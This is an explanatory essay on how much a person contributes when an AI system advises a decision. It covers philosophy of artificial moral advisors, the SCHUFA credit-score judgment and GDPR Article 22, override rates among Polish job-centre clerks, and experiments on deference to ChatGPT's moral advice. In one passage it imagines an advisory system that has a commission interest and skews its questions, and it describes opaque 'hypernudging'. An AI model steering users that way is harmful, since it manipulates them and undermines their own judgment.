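# How much a person contributes when an AI system advises on a decision

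## What a person can contribute when a system recommends a decision

Computer systems advise people on medical treatment, credit, hiring and moral questions. User participation is what the person contributes to a decision made with such a system's advice. Designs differ considerably in how much they leave to the person. Some need only a yes or a no, some need the person's values before they can start, and some mostly ask questions. Philosophers call software that helps people make moral decisions an artificial moral advisor, and they disagree about how much of the thinking it can take over before the decision stops being the person's own.

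For example, a woman might have to decide whether her father, who has dementia, should move into a care home. She has the legal authority to choose for him. He has fallen twice this winter, but he has said for years that he wants to stay in his own house, and she once promised him that he could. Software could be involved in this decision in at least four ways.

The system could make the decision itself. It reads a man's medical file, the record of his falls and the family's bank statements, concludes that he should move, and reserves a room. His daughter accepts this because she agreed in advance to accept whatever it decided.

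Or the system could work out the same answer, show it to her and wait. Her only role is to accept or reject it. This arrangement is called recommendation acceptance.

In a value-input design the system needs something from her first. She ranks what matters to her, say her father's safety above his wishes and both above the cost, and the system recommends whatever follows from the ranking. (Some versions infer the ranking from her earlier choices instead.)

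In an interactive design, she answers before the system does, saying that he should stay at home because she promised. The system then prompts her to consider whether the promise covered a time when he would no longer recognise the house, and whether she would hold a friend to a promise like that. She may change her answer or her view of promises, or keep both.

In all four cases, the father could end up in the same room of the same care home. The cases differ in how much of the decision came from his daughter.

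### Lara and Deckers's division

In 2020 the philosophers Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers sorted the ways of using AI to improve people's moral decisions into three kinds. Exhaustive enhancement leaves the decision entirely to a machine, which people obey. Lara and Deckers imagined that the machine could control behaviour directly, for instance through a brain implant, or that a machine or political system could punish anyone who deviated. Auxiliary enhancement is their name for the value-input design, where the person supplies criteria, receives advice and considers it. Socratic enhancement is their name for the interactive design, after Socrates's habit of questioning people's answers to expose their flaws.

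In *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, Lara (2021) roughly ranked technologies by how much they involve the user. The user's involvement is zero when a drug or a controlling computer system does the work. It is modest when the user supplies values and then accepts or rejects the result. It is dominant only when the user proposes a solution and defends it under questioning. Lara wrote that in every case short of that dialogue, technology, "in one way or another, decided for the individual". This includes systems that take the user's values as input, because the user can enter values without reflecting on them and never has to follow how they lead to the recommendation.

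The verdict is stronger than Lara's own survey of the designs supports. Lara also discusses nudges, which fall between machines that people obey and advisors that work from people's values. A nudge changes how a choice looks in order to steer people without forbidding anything. Lara distinguishes nudges that exploit mental shortcuts from nudges that make people stop and think. As an example of the first kind, he cites a proposal for companion robots that would use small rewards and discouragements to bring their owners round to John Rawls's principles of justice. He objects that the owners would have minimal freedom to resist, because the push bypasses their reasoning. An example of the second kind is a proposal for robots that would pass on the practical advice of the ancient Stoics, such as not worrying about what one cannot control. Lara grants that such nudges may even improve autonomy.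 If they do, a system can stop well short of Socratic dialogue and still leave people more in charge of their decisions than before, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that it decided for them.

Plain recommendation acceptance is also hard to classify. The daughter can refuse the advice without penalty, so the design is not exhaustive. It is not auxiliary either, because she has given the system no values to work from. But much ordinary advice software works this way.

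Volkman and Gabriels (2023), in *AI Moral Enhancement*, put the important boundary in a different place. They keep the terms "exhaustive" and "auxiliary" but count conversational AI mentors as auxiliary, alongside advisors that work from a user's values. On their account, a system is auxiliary if the person who consults it makes the final decision. Lara thinks this is not enough, since a person can make the final decision and do almost none of the thinking.

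### First answer, values, reasoning and final say

"Involvement" covers at least four contributions. A person can form an answer before hearing the system's, supply the values that bear on the question, reason from values and facts to a conclusion, and have the final say. The table shows what each arrangement requires of the daughter, though she is free to do more.

| Arrangement | First answer | Values | Reasoning | Final say |
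|---|---|---|---|---|
| The system decides | No | No | No | No |
| Recommendation acceptance | No | No | No | Yes |
| Value-input design | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Interactive design | Yes | Yes, open to revision | Yes, in dialogue | Yes |

The contributions need not accumulate from the top of the table to the bottom, although its layout suggests that they do. For example, the daughter could enter her ranking and authorise the system to act on it without checking with her again. She would then have supplied the values but given up the final say. She could also set aside her own preferences and ask only what her father would have wanted, in which case she would do all the reasoning but the values would be his.

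A person's first answer gives her something to compare the advice with, even if she then drops that answer. If she had no view before seeing the advice, neither she nor anyone else can easily tell whether it changed her mind. Lara and Deckers wanted the person to give her own view before the system gives advice, and to make the final decision afterward.

Engineers were grading the division of labour between people and machines decades before this debate. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed the remote control of undersea vehicles and set out a ten-level scale of automation that many later scales built on. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, proposed a five-level scale for AI agents, meaning software that carries out tasks such as researching and writing a report. Each level is defined by the user's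 role. An operator directs the work and calls on the agent for help. A collaborator shares the planning and the work with the agent. A consultant gives feedback and preferences while the agent leads, an approver steps in only when the agent gets stuck or needs a signature, and an observer can watch the logs and press an emergency off-switch. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts this scale for sorting agents by risk. The approver closely resembles the daughter under recommendation acceptance, and Feng and colleagues worry about "meaningless rubber stamping" at that level. But the engineering scales grade control over a task, not over values. An operator can direct every step of a job without ever asking whether it is worth doing, and the daughter, having thought for weeks about her promise, can be only an observer while an agent handles all the paperwork of the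 move. This literature also uses "autonomy" to describe the agent rather than the person. Feng and colleagues mean how far developers have designed an agent to run without its user, so more autonomy means the user participates less.

### Autonomy, deference and reflective equilibrium

Moral philosophy is concerned with the person's autonomy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes being autonomous as governing oneself and acting on considerations that belong to one's authentic self and do not simply come from outside.

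This is different from having many options. Julian Savulescu and Ingmar Persson imagined a "God Machine", a computer that stops people only when they are about to do something gravely harmful or unjust. They argued that people living under it would still act freely, because someone so decent that cruelty never occurs to them is no less free than someone cruel. Lara bases his case on autonomy as self-determination rather than on the loss of options. Self-determination requires that people have given their values some rational consideration and identify with them, and that they have enough confidence and self-control to act on them.

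The idea of "identifying" with one's values owes much to Harry Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin. Frankfurt observed that people have desires about their desires. The daughter may want the phone calls at three in the morning to end, and may also want that wish not to settle her father's future. On Frankfurt's account, she acts freely when the desire that moves her is the one she wholeheartedly wants to be moved by. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* point out that Frankfurt was writing about free will. Others developed his account into a theory of autonomy. Dworkin at first required people to identify with their desires, but by 1988 he required only that they be capable of asking whether they do. He also required "procedural independence", which the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical* explains as reflection free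 from obstructions such as manipulation, coercion and psychological disturbance.

Dworkin's condition about manipulation addresses the problem that a person's reflective judgments can be as tainted as the desires they approve. If a system has told the daughter every evening for a year that safety comes first, her considered approval of putting safety first is weaker evidence of her autonomy than it seems. Asking whether she approves of that approval raises the same problem, as does every further level of approval. Some philosophers, including John Christman and Alfred Mele, therefore argue that whether a person is autonomous now depends on how they came to be the way they are. Others drop the search for an authentic self and count a person as autonomous if they can deliberate and respond to reasons.

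Philosophers who require only procedural independence can say that the daughter could autonomously hand the whole decision to a machine, provided she chose to do so freely and after thought. Those who also require substantive independence disagree, because they think a person who lives under someone else's command is not autonomous, even if they freely put themselves there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the standard reply, that this view reserves autonomy for ways of life that happen to be acceptable under a particular theory. Lara and Deckers clearly belong to the second group, since they describe people who follow an exhaustive system as surrendering their moral autonomy.

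A person can be autonomous in general without being autonomous in every decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of addicted smokers, who are autonomous people but helpless about one habit. Delegating one decision need not make anyone less autonomous overall, though delegating most of them might. The entry also separates basic autonomy, which most adults have, from an ideal of full authenticity that perhaps nobody reaches. Lara's demands are closer to the ideal. Plenty of people choose a care home in a bad week, on a cousin's recommendation and without Socratic scrutiny, and nobody says that the cousin decided for them. Since people can fail Lara's standard when no machine is involved, failing it does not by itself show that a machine made the decision.

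The cousin raises a different worry, which philosophers call moral deference. This means believing a moral claim because someone said it, without judging the reasons for it. In *Moral Testimony*, Hills (2013) starts with a person who wonders whether it is permissible to eat meat, asks a friend and takes her word for it. Many people find something off about this, and Hills goes through the possible explanations. Perhaps there is no moral knowledge to pass on, or testimony cannot transmit it. Perhaps the person ought to work toward moral understanding and use that instead, or perhaps the habit of deferring damages their character. Or the unease may be a mistake, and trusting a trustworthy source is right and rational in morals as elsewhere. The explanation about understanding bears most directly on advice from machines. According to *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony*, both Hills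 and Sarah McGrath have argued that deferring is incompatible with morally worthy action. A person can do the right thing on someone's say-so without understanding why it is right.

When the daughter accepts the system's estimate of her father's risk of another fall, she relies on it as she would on a doctor. If she also accepts its judgment that her promise no longer binds her, she defers to it on a moral question. A recommendation to move him, given without reasons, implies both claims, so she can defer on the promise without noticing. There is a reasonable case for letting her do so. If the system really does judge such questions better than she does, insisting on working out the answer herself puts her father at risk for the sake of her own understanding.

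A person who does not defer needs a way to move from values to a decision and sometimes back to the values. Rawls called the goal reflective equilibrium. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes a method of revising principles to fit particular judgments, and judgments to fit principles, while taking account of the arguments and theories that bear on them. The daughter holds the principle that one keeps promises. She also judges that it would be wrong to leave her father alone at night. If she cannot afford a night carer, she has to revise one of them. She might decide that a promise lapses when the person it protects can no longer benefit from it, or that some danger is acceptable if it lets him be at home. She reaches equilibrium when the principle and the judgment agree. The equilibrium is wide if she has also weighed rival moral views and the arguments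 for them, and narrow if she has only made her existing views consistent. If she types in a ranking of her values once and never revisits it, she can move only from the values to the answer.

### Three questions for judging who decided

These ideas suggest three questions to put to any decision on which a system has advised.

1. Would the outcome have differed if the person had contributed something else?
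2. Can the person say why the decision follows from their values?
3. Would the person still endorse the decision if they knew what had influenced them?

Examining each contribution separately is more informative than asking whether the person could have changed the outcome. If a veto counts, the daughter could have changed it under recommendation acceptance simply by refusing. Different values would have changed nothing there unless they had led her to refuse, whereas in the value-input design a different ranking would have produced a different recommendation.

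Even then, a negative answer does not prove that the system decided. The God Machine would stop a man from attacking his neighbour, so the outcome is the same whatever he wants. But a man who never wished to attack anyone has still decided for himself to leave the neighbour alone. In a more ordinary case, the father's condition may be so bad that every sensible ranking leads to the care home.

Critics of moral deference care about whether she can give reasons, but this test also fails in some cases. People often cannot justify judgments that are entirely their own, with no machine involved. Volkman and Gabriels describe the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's experiments with a taboo story written to rule out the obvious objections, in which a brother and sister have sex once, with mutual consent and contraception. Most respondents rejected it on intuition and then looked for arguments. Many kept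 their verdict even after repeatedly failing to find one that worked. The opposite error is just as possible, since a daughter who has read the system's explanation can repeat it fluently without having tested it against anything she believes.

The question about influence identifies cases that the other two miss. For example, the interactive system might belong to a company that earns a commission from care homes, and it might ask often about falls but hardly ever about loneliness. The daughter gave the first answer and did the reasoning, and she would have kept her father at home if she had argued differently. She can also explain her decision. But if she learned about the commission, she might well want to take back both the decision and her reasons for it.

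A person who asks what influenced her decision might never find out. Lara takes up the legal scholar Karen Yeung's idea of "hypernudging", in which a system learns from a person's past behaviour and keeps adjusting how it presents the options, using algorithms too opaque for the person to inspect. People influenced this way have the most reason to ask what moved them, but they are also the least likely to find out. Even if they do find out and still endorse the decision, their endorsement may itself be a product of the influence.

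So most combinations of answers are possible. With the value-input system, the daughter's ranking determined the outcome, yet she may be unable to say why putting safety first means choosing this home rather than a carer who comes at night. With recommendation acceptance, the system would have given the same advice to anyone with that medical file, yet she may read its reasons, agree with them, and explain the move to her brother in her own words. And a daughter who let the system decide everything, because she knew guilt would stop her from ever deciding, may endorse the result knowing how it was reached.

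## A credit score that settled the loan: the SCHUFA judgment

The daughter in the care-home example was deciding for her own family. In commercial use, the person the system advises is more often an employee deciding about a stranger, who contributes nothing to the decision. One such stranger, identified in court papers as OQ, applied for a loan. The lender refused after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a private German company that tells businesses how creditworthy people are.

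OQ asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held on her and to erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and outlined its method. It would not say which factors it had used or how much each one counted, citing trade secrecy. It also said that it only supplied information and that its business partners made the decisions.

If SCHUFA was right about that, EU rules on automated decisions did not apply to it. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which interprets EU law for national courts, rejected the argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (case C-634/21). The judgment is about as close as any court has come to ruling on who makes a decision when one party calculates a score and another signs the decision based on it.

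### The score and the bank

A SCHUFA score is a probability that a person will do something in future, such as repay a loan. SCHUFA's software groups the person with others who share certain characteristics, and predicts that she will behave as they did. SCHUFA then sends the score to the bank.

Formally, the bank's employee has the final say and can lend to someone with a bad score, which makes this recommendation acceptance. But the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which heard OQ's case first, found that when a consumer applies for a loan, an insufficient score leads the bank to refuse "in almost all cases". It also found that the score normally determines whether and how a business will contract with someone. The employee would also struggle to challenge the score, since the bank generally does not know what went into it.

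### Why the Court called the score a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. An organisation may automate such a decision only if doing so is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person ask for a human to intervene, give their view and contest the result. The Court read the article as a prohibition that applies whether or not anyone complains.

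Article 22 applies only if there is a decision, it rests solely on automated processing, and its effects are serious enough. SCHUFA argued, in effect, that only the bank had made a decision. The Court answered that the GDPR does not define "decision" and that the word is broad enough to include the result of a credit calculation. It then applied the automation condition to the making of the score, which involved no human, rather than to the bank's handling of the application. It considered the bank's conduct only under the third condition, as evidence of how much the score affected OQ. Because the bank drew "strongly" on the score, and a low score nearly always meant refusal, the score played a "determining role" in the granting of credit. Producing the score was therefore itself an automated decision.

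The Court also pointed out that SCHUFA's reading would leave a gap when two companies split the work. People have a right to meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision, but only from whoever makes the decision. If the bank alone had made the decision, OQ could not have demanded this information from SCHUFA, and the bank could not have provided it because it did not have it.

So the test depends on the score's actual influence, not on who signs. If an employee reads each score, refuses everyone below the cut-off and signs every letter by hand, the score is still a decision. The same score may be only preparation at another bank that regularly lends to low scorers after looking at their income and savings. This is awkward for SCHUFA, because whether its calculation falls under Article 22 depends on what its customers do with the score.

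The judgment did not make credit scoring illegal. The Court sent the case back to the Wiesbaden court to decide whether Germany's law on scoring authorises what SCHUFA does. The Wiesbaden judges had serious doubts, partly because the law regulates the use of scores and not their production. The Court did not rule on whether the bank's refusal was also an automated decision.

### How strong the reliance must be, and who could prove it

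The Court used "strongly", "determining role" and "in almost all cases" without saying whether they mark the same threshold. A bank that refuses 96 of every 100 low scorers presumably meets the threshold. It is much less clear whether a bank does if it refuses 70, lends to all of them at a higher interest rate, or feeds the score into its own model with a dozen other inputs.

The Court also did not have to establish how the bank behaved. It relied on the referring court's description, as Verfassungsblog (2023), a forum for legal commentary, pointed out. In a later case the facts may be disputed, and a refusal rate will not settle them. If the bank refuses 96 of 100 low scorers, but 90 of those 96 would have failed its separate income check anyway, the score made a difference to at most six people. If only 30 would have failed the check, the score made a difference to as many as 66, though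 the refusal rate is still 96%.

A better test would compare applicants just above the cut-off with applicants just below it. Two people whose scores differ by a point are about equally likely to repay, so if the bank refuses 20% of those just above and 95% of those just below, the score almost certainly caused the jump. If the refusal rate changed only gradually across the cut-off, that would suggest employees were weighing other things.

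But the applicant cannot run this comparison, because she has only her own refusal letter. SCHUFA cannot easily run it either, unless its customers report their decisions back. The bank has the records but little reason to volunteer them. The GDPR puts some of the burden on the companies by requiring organisations that process personal data to be able to demonstrate that they comply with its principles, and a regulator can demand documents. Someone in authority still has to ask for the right comparison.

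### Explaining the score

A second credit case, C-203/22, concerned what people are entitled to learn about a decision that counts as automated. An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because she had failed an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. Yet her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025).

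On 27 February 2025 the Court ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of how the decision was reached. According to the CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must enable her "to understand and challenge the automated decision". The company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data, but it does not have to hand over its algorithm, which few customers could use. The Court suggested that a company might do this by telling people how much the result would have changed if their data had been different. Trade secrecy, SCHUFA's ground for refusing OQ, is no longer enough by itself to justify a refusal. According to Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a dispute over secrets can be heard in private.

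This is a real gain for someone in OQ's position, but it covers only the score, not the bank's decision. SCHUFA could tell her that two fewer late payments would have raised her score above the cut-off, but not whether the bank would then have lent to her. The right to an explanation is also somewhat circular, because she has it only if the score was an automated decision, and to show that it was, she may need to know how strongly the bank relied on it.

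### "Meaningful human involvement" in the UK

Under the UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is now based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of personal characteristics. The main provisions came into force on 5 February 2026.

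The same Act loosened the rules on automated decisions. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". A ban with exceptions remains mainly for decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as data on health, ethnicity or religion. For other significant decisions, a company may rely entirely on software if it informs the people affected and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Public Law Project objected in *Written evidence for the Data (Use and Access) Bill Public Bill Committee* that this takes away an existing right for every decision outside the sensitive category.

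The change also affects what companies gain from adding a human reviewer. A reviewer could make an otherwise forbidden decision lawful under the old rule, but now one whose involvement counts as meaningful mostly spares the company the safeguards. Companies therefore still have some reason to employ a reviewer who does very little and to overstate that person's role. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report on automated decisions that the London Office of Technology and Innovation produced with the law firm Shoosmiths, says review must be "more than a token gesture" and calls for it to be timely, meaningful and competent.

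The Act does not define "meaningful". With Parliament's approval, ministers may make regulations stating that particular kinds of case do or do not involve a human meaningfully. On 31 March 2026, the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, opened a consultation on its guidance.

Parliament wrote a weaker test into the same section for the intelligence services. Under it, a decision is entirely automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity "to accept, reject or influence" it. The difference matters when a person simply accepts a system's recommendations. A loan officer who handles 200 applications in an eight-hour day, for example, has less than two and a half minutes for each. Her screen shows a score and two buttons. Under the intelligence services' test, her decisions would not be automated, because she could always press the other button. Under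 the general test they probably would be, since they rest almost entirely on profiling and she has neither the time nor the information to assess the score. Under the CJEU's approach, the score is already a decision if she almost always follows it, so there would be little need to assess her work.

### Proposals to change Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law that would amend Article 22 of the GDPR. AK Europa's *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026), a position paper from the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, describes the aim as to move away from the general ban on automated decisions and make them easier. EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights groups, criticised all of the package's changes to the GDPR and wrote that some "would undermine core elements of the Regulation".

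Much of the dispute concerns the word "necessary" in the exception for contracts. On a strict reading, automating a loan decision is not necessary if the bank's staff could make it. The Commission wanted to rule out that reading.

The member states, negotiating in the Council of the EU, at first seemed unwilling to weaken Article 22. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reported that a first compromise draft left out the proposal to do so. The revised draft of 21 May 2026, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), again describes Article 22 as a right not to be subject to automated decisions. But a recital, one of the explanatory passages that precede the binding articles, states that a company may still fully automate a decision even if a human could have taken it. Under that reading, a lender could invoke the contract exception much more easily, and applicants would depend on the right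 to ask for a human afterwards.

The Council settled its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Talks between the institutions must wait for the European Parliament to adopt its own position, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. In *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), Rudl expected Parliament to do so in February. As of early December 2026, Article 22 still has the wording that the Court interpreted in OQ's case.

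### What a low override rate shows

Applying any of these legal tests requires evidence of what people do with a system's output. The easiest figure to get is the override rate, the share of recommendations that the human changes. The Wiesbaden court's phrase "almost all cases" is a rough version of it.

From 2014, Polish job centres sorted unemployed people into three categories that determined what help they could get. A clerk interviewed each person and entered the answers to 24 questions, and the computer assigned a category. People in the third category could get very little of the help on offer. Officially the computer only advised, and clerks could change the result. *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (Jędrzej Niklas, Karolina Sztandar-Sztanderska and Katarzyna Szymielewicz, 2015), a study for the Panoptykon Foundation, reported that clerks changed the result in fewer than one case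 in a hundred. It linked this to lack of time, fear of repercussions from superiors and a belief that the computer was objective. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the scheme in 2018 because the rules on what data it used belonged in an act of parliament. The government abandoned the scheme in 2019.

The figure alone does not establish that the clerks were rubber-stamping, though they may well have been, given what the researchers learned about working conditions. In an invented example, two job centres each process 1,000 people. A category counts as wrong if experienced advisers with plenty of time would have chosen a different one.

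| | Accurate system, attentive clerk | Poor system, inattentive clerk |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong categories from the computer | 10 | 200 |
| Wrong categories the clerk corrects | 8 | 8 |
| Right categories the clerk changes by mistake | 2 | 2 |
| Override rate | 1% | 1% |
| Share of the computer's errors caught | 80% | 4% |
| People left in the wrong category | 4 | 194 |

The clerks changed ten categories each, so their override rates are identical, but one caught most of the errors and the other missed nearly all. A high override rate would be just as ambiguous, since a careless clerk can change many correct categories.

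The override rate is more informative when the system's error rate is also known, because clerks can correct at most one error with each change. If they change 1% of categories and the computer is wrong in 20% of cases, they catch at most one error in twenty. The Polish clerks changed fewer than 1% of categories, so they can have caught half the errors only if the computer was wrong less than 2% of the time. Such accuracy would be remarkable for a 24-item questionnaire. But "wrong" is hard to define here, because the categories also reflected a view about who should get scarce help, and a clerk could apply the official criteria perfectly while thinking them unfair.

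To estimate the error rate, a job centre could ask experienced advisers to reassess a random sample of cases without seeing the computer's category. The sample has to include cases that the clerk left unchanged, because any missed errors would be among them. The centre could also add some deliberately wrong categories to the clerks' queue, count how many they catch, and correct the rest before anyone loses help. The attentive clerk in the table would catch about 80% of them and the inattentive one about 4%, if the planted errors were about as hard to spot as real ones.

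Clerks could also record their own category before the computer shows its answer. If a clerk working alone agrees with the computer 99% of the time, her low override rate reflects agreement. If she agrees 75% of the time alone and 99% of the time after seeing the answer, she is either changing her mind or giving in. Experiments on advice can help explain which, but the Polish override figures don't show what the clerks would have chosen on their own.

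Working records are easier to collect but harder to interpret. A clerk who closes most files in 20 seconds without opening the interview notes is probably not reviewing them, though an experienced one may recognise an easy case quickly. Better evidence is whether she slows down on unusual cases and makes most of her changes there. It also matters whether the office requires a written justification only when she disagrees, because this discourages even attentive clerks from acting on their doubts. Some disagreement is also missing from the records. A clerk who thinks the computer will put a man in the wrong category can rephrase a question or enter a more favourable answer before it calculates anything, and the record will then show that she accepted its recommendation.

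## Accepting a chatbot's advice in experiments

The Polish job centres never asked clerks for their own answer before showing them the computer's. Experimenters can do so, or they can give some people one recommendation and others the opposite, then compare their decisions. Researchers have done both with moral advice from chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. These chatbots run on large language models, AI systems that learn to produce text from enormous amounts of existing text. In most of the experiments, people have little to do except read a recommendation and accept or reject it.

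### Weight of advice

Psychologists often measure the effect of advice by how much of the distance toward it a person moves. This share is called the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

For example, the daughter might put her father's risk of another fall this year at 30%. The system's estimate is 70%, and after seeing it she settles on 42%. She has moved 12 of the 40 points between her estimate and the system's, so the weight is 12/40 = 0.3. The weight is 0 if she ignores the advice, 1 if she adopts it completely, and negative if she moves away from it. If her own estimate had also been 70%, the formula would divide by zero, and her answers wouldn't show whether the advice had influenced her.

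*Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) summarises earlier research which found that people give more weight to advice when it is better and less when they are confident in their own judgment.

An average weight of 0.3 across ten people could mean that all of them moved 30% of the way towards the advice, or that three adopted it and seven ignored it. *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (2021) therefore analyses separately whether people changed their answers and how far they moved if they did. People's beliefs beforehand strongly affected whether they changed their answers but only weakly affected how far they moved.

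The formula needs numerical answers, so it does not work when people can only say yes or no. It also can't show why someone changed their answer. The daughter gets the same 0.3 whether she studied the record of her father's falls or assumed the computer's answer was better than hers.

### The footbridge dilemma, with and without reasons

Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, used a yes-or-no question that philosophers have debated for decades. A runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and the only way to stop it is to push a stranger off a footbridge into its path, which will kill him. The question is whether it is right to push him.

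Each of the 1,269 participants read one piece of advice. It was for or against pushing, it came with an argument or without one, and its supposed source was either ChatGPT or a human moral advisor. This is a 2×2×2 design, with eight versions and roughly 160 people for each. The results for advice under ChatGPT's name were:

| | Approved after advice to push | Approved after advice not to push | Gap |
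|---|---|---|---|
| With an argument | 70% | 27% | 43 points |
| Without an argument | 77% | 23% | 54 points |

If the groups were otherwise alike, the share of people whose answer depended on which advice they got is at least as large as the gap. So at least half of those who received a bare recommendation would have answered differently after the opposite recommendation, even though they had the final say.

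The argument did not make the advice more effective. The gap was 11 points larger without one, though with groups this small that difference could easily be chance. Arguments also made no difference when the advice was attributed to a human. *Justification optional*, the version published in 2026, proposes that people may take advice because it spares them from resolving the dilemma themselves. This is plausible, but the pattern of answers doesn't establish that anyone wanted to avoid the decision. One way to check would be to offer some participants a coin toss, which would also spare them the decision but has no apparent moral knowledge. If people followed the coin as readily as ChatGPT, the explanation would look much stronger.

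All eight versions included advice, so the percentages do not show which of the two recommendations influenced people. Ikeda had made this criticism of an earlier footbridge experiment by the same team, and ran a survey in Japan that included 111 people who got no advice. Of these, 22.5% approved of pushing. If a similar share of the people who read ChatGPT's advice in the other experiment would have approved without it, the advice in favour of pushing accounted for nearly all of the difference, and the advice against had almost no effect.

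But Ikeda did not find that pattern among another 1,814 people. Either ChatGPT or an unnamed expert advised each person on one of four questions. In the footbridge dilemma, advice had no significant effect in either direction. Advice did affect judgments in the switch version, where pulling a lever diverts the trolley onto a track with one worker. Ikeda argues this is because advice has less influence on judgments that come from negative emotions, and pushing a man to his death provokes more of these emotions than pulling a lever.

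That doesn't explain why the same dilemma produced a gap of 43 or 54 points elsewhere. Ikeda had about 113 people for each version of the advice, enough to clearly show a gap that large. The samples and the wording of the advice both differed. The large footbridge effect deserves some caution until someone tests both sets of materials on the same population.

The experiment used answers that ChatGPT gave in December 2022, and Krügel and colleagues note that it has since stopped taking sides on this dilemma. Their figures therefore describe what people do when a chatbot takes a side and don't measure how often chatbots take one.

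### Selling a laptop to an uncle

*People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) reports three UK studies of everyday conflicts between self-interest and other people's interests. In one dilemma, someone has agreed to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200 and then finds a stranger online who would pay $300. Participants answered on a slider from −50, the selfish option, to 50, the generous one.

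In the first study, 189 people read four sentences of advice on each of six dilemmas. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, wrote all of the advice. Half the participants believed this, and the others believed that the author was "Frederick Shields, who holds a PhD in philosophy". People who got selfish advice answered about 13 points more selfishly than people who got generous advice. Participants' beliefs about the author made no detectable difference to this gap, although they rated the philosopher as more reliable.

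Wolff reports a similar result in a doctoral dissertation. People made a moral decision, received advice from an AI or a human, and decided again. They were much less likely to keep their first decision when the advice opposed it, and AI and human advice had comparable effects.

The second study tested whether a bad track record would discourage people from taking a chatbot's advice. The 490 participants first gave their own answer to a dilemma, then tried "AdviceAI", which was GPT-4o instructed to be either very useful or useless. When one participant asked the useless version how to handle a group project in which teammates weren't doing their share, it recommended daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plants. On average, people rated the useless version's advice at −33 and the useful version's at 38.

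Participants then read what was presented as AdviceAI's view on the original dilemma, but was in fact one of the sensible passages from the first study. The published estimates imply that selfish advice moved people about 18 points toward selfishness, whether AdviceAI's earlier advice had been helpful or absurd. Generous advice moved them about 6 points if the earlier advice had been helpful and 11 if it had been absurd. The study could have missed a moderate effect of AdviceAI's record, but there is no sign of the large drop in influence that one might expect after absurd advice.

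People had not forgotten the bad advice. When they rated AdviceAI again at the end, they still scored the useless version 30 points lower than the useful one. But the useless version's score had risen from −33 to about zero after a single sensible answer, so people seem to have judged the latest answer largely on its own merits.

In the third study, all 663 participants first used the helpful AdviceAI and then received selfish advice. One group got the original reasons, such as what the extra $100 could pay for. A second group got a recommendation and a neutral summary of the situation. The third group got absurd reasons, including that laptops may become sentient and feel underappreciated if priced at $200.

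People moved 6.94 points toward the selfish option after a recommendation with no reasons, and 6.93 points away from it after one with absurd reasons. Good reasons did not have a significantly greater effect than no reasons.

The answers moved fairly little. In the good-reasons and no-reasons groups combined, the average answer fell from 25.3 to 16.9. If the advice counts as a recommendation of −50, its weight was (16.9 − 25.3)/(−50 − 25.3), or about 0.11, so on average, final answers still came mostly from people's first answers.

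### Whether people deferred

Landes and colleagues conclude that people were deferring to the chatbot's recommendation instead of judging its reasons for themselves. On this account, people check each answer for obvious nonsense and, if they find none, give the recommendation some weight, a rule of thumb the researchers describe as "seems good enough".

The absurd-reasons group fits this account well. AdviceAI cited fortune-telling squirrels to this group. A patient who trusts her doctor will stop trusting him if he does the same, because she can recognize that warning sign without understanding the medicine. The result also rules out the explanation that people become more selfish whenever someone asks them the same question twice.

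The argument rests mainly on the comparison between good reasons and no reasons, which is weaker evidence than it appears. The two groups together moved 8.4 points on average. Since the group without reasons moved about 7, the group with good reasons must have moved roughly 10. A rough calculation from the published statistics suggests that the true advantage of good reasons could be anything from slightly below zero to about 7 points. An advantage of 7 points would double the effect of the recommendation. Although the study did not find that reasons helped, its results do not rule out that they did.

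Giving reasons also adds little in the laptop dilemma, because participants already know that $300 is more than $200, and the version without reasons repeats both prices. A participant might read the bare recommendation, think again about the money, and decide that the uncle will cope. She would then have changed her mind for a reason she supplied herself. Or she might have accepted the answer first and looked for an argument afterwards, like Haidt's respondents.

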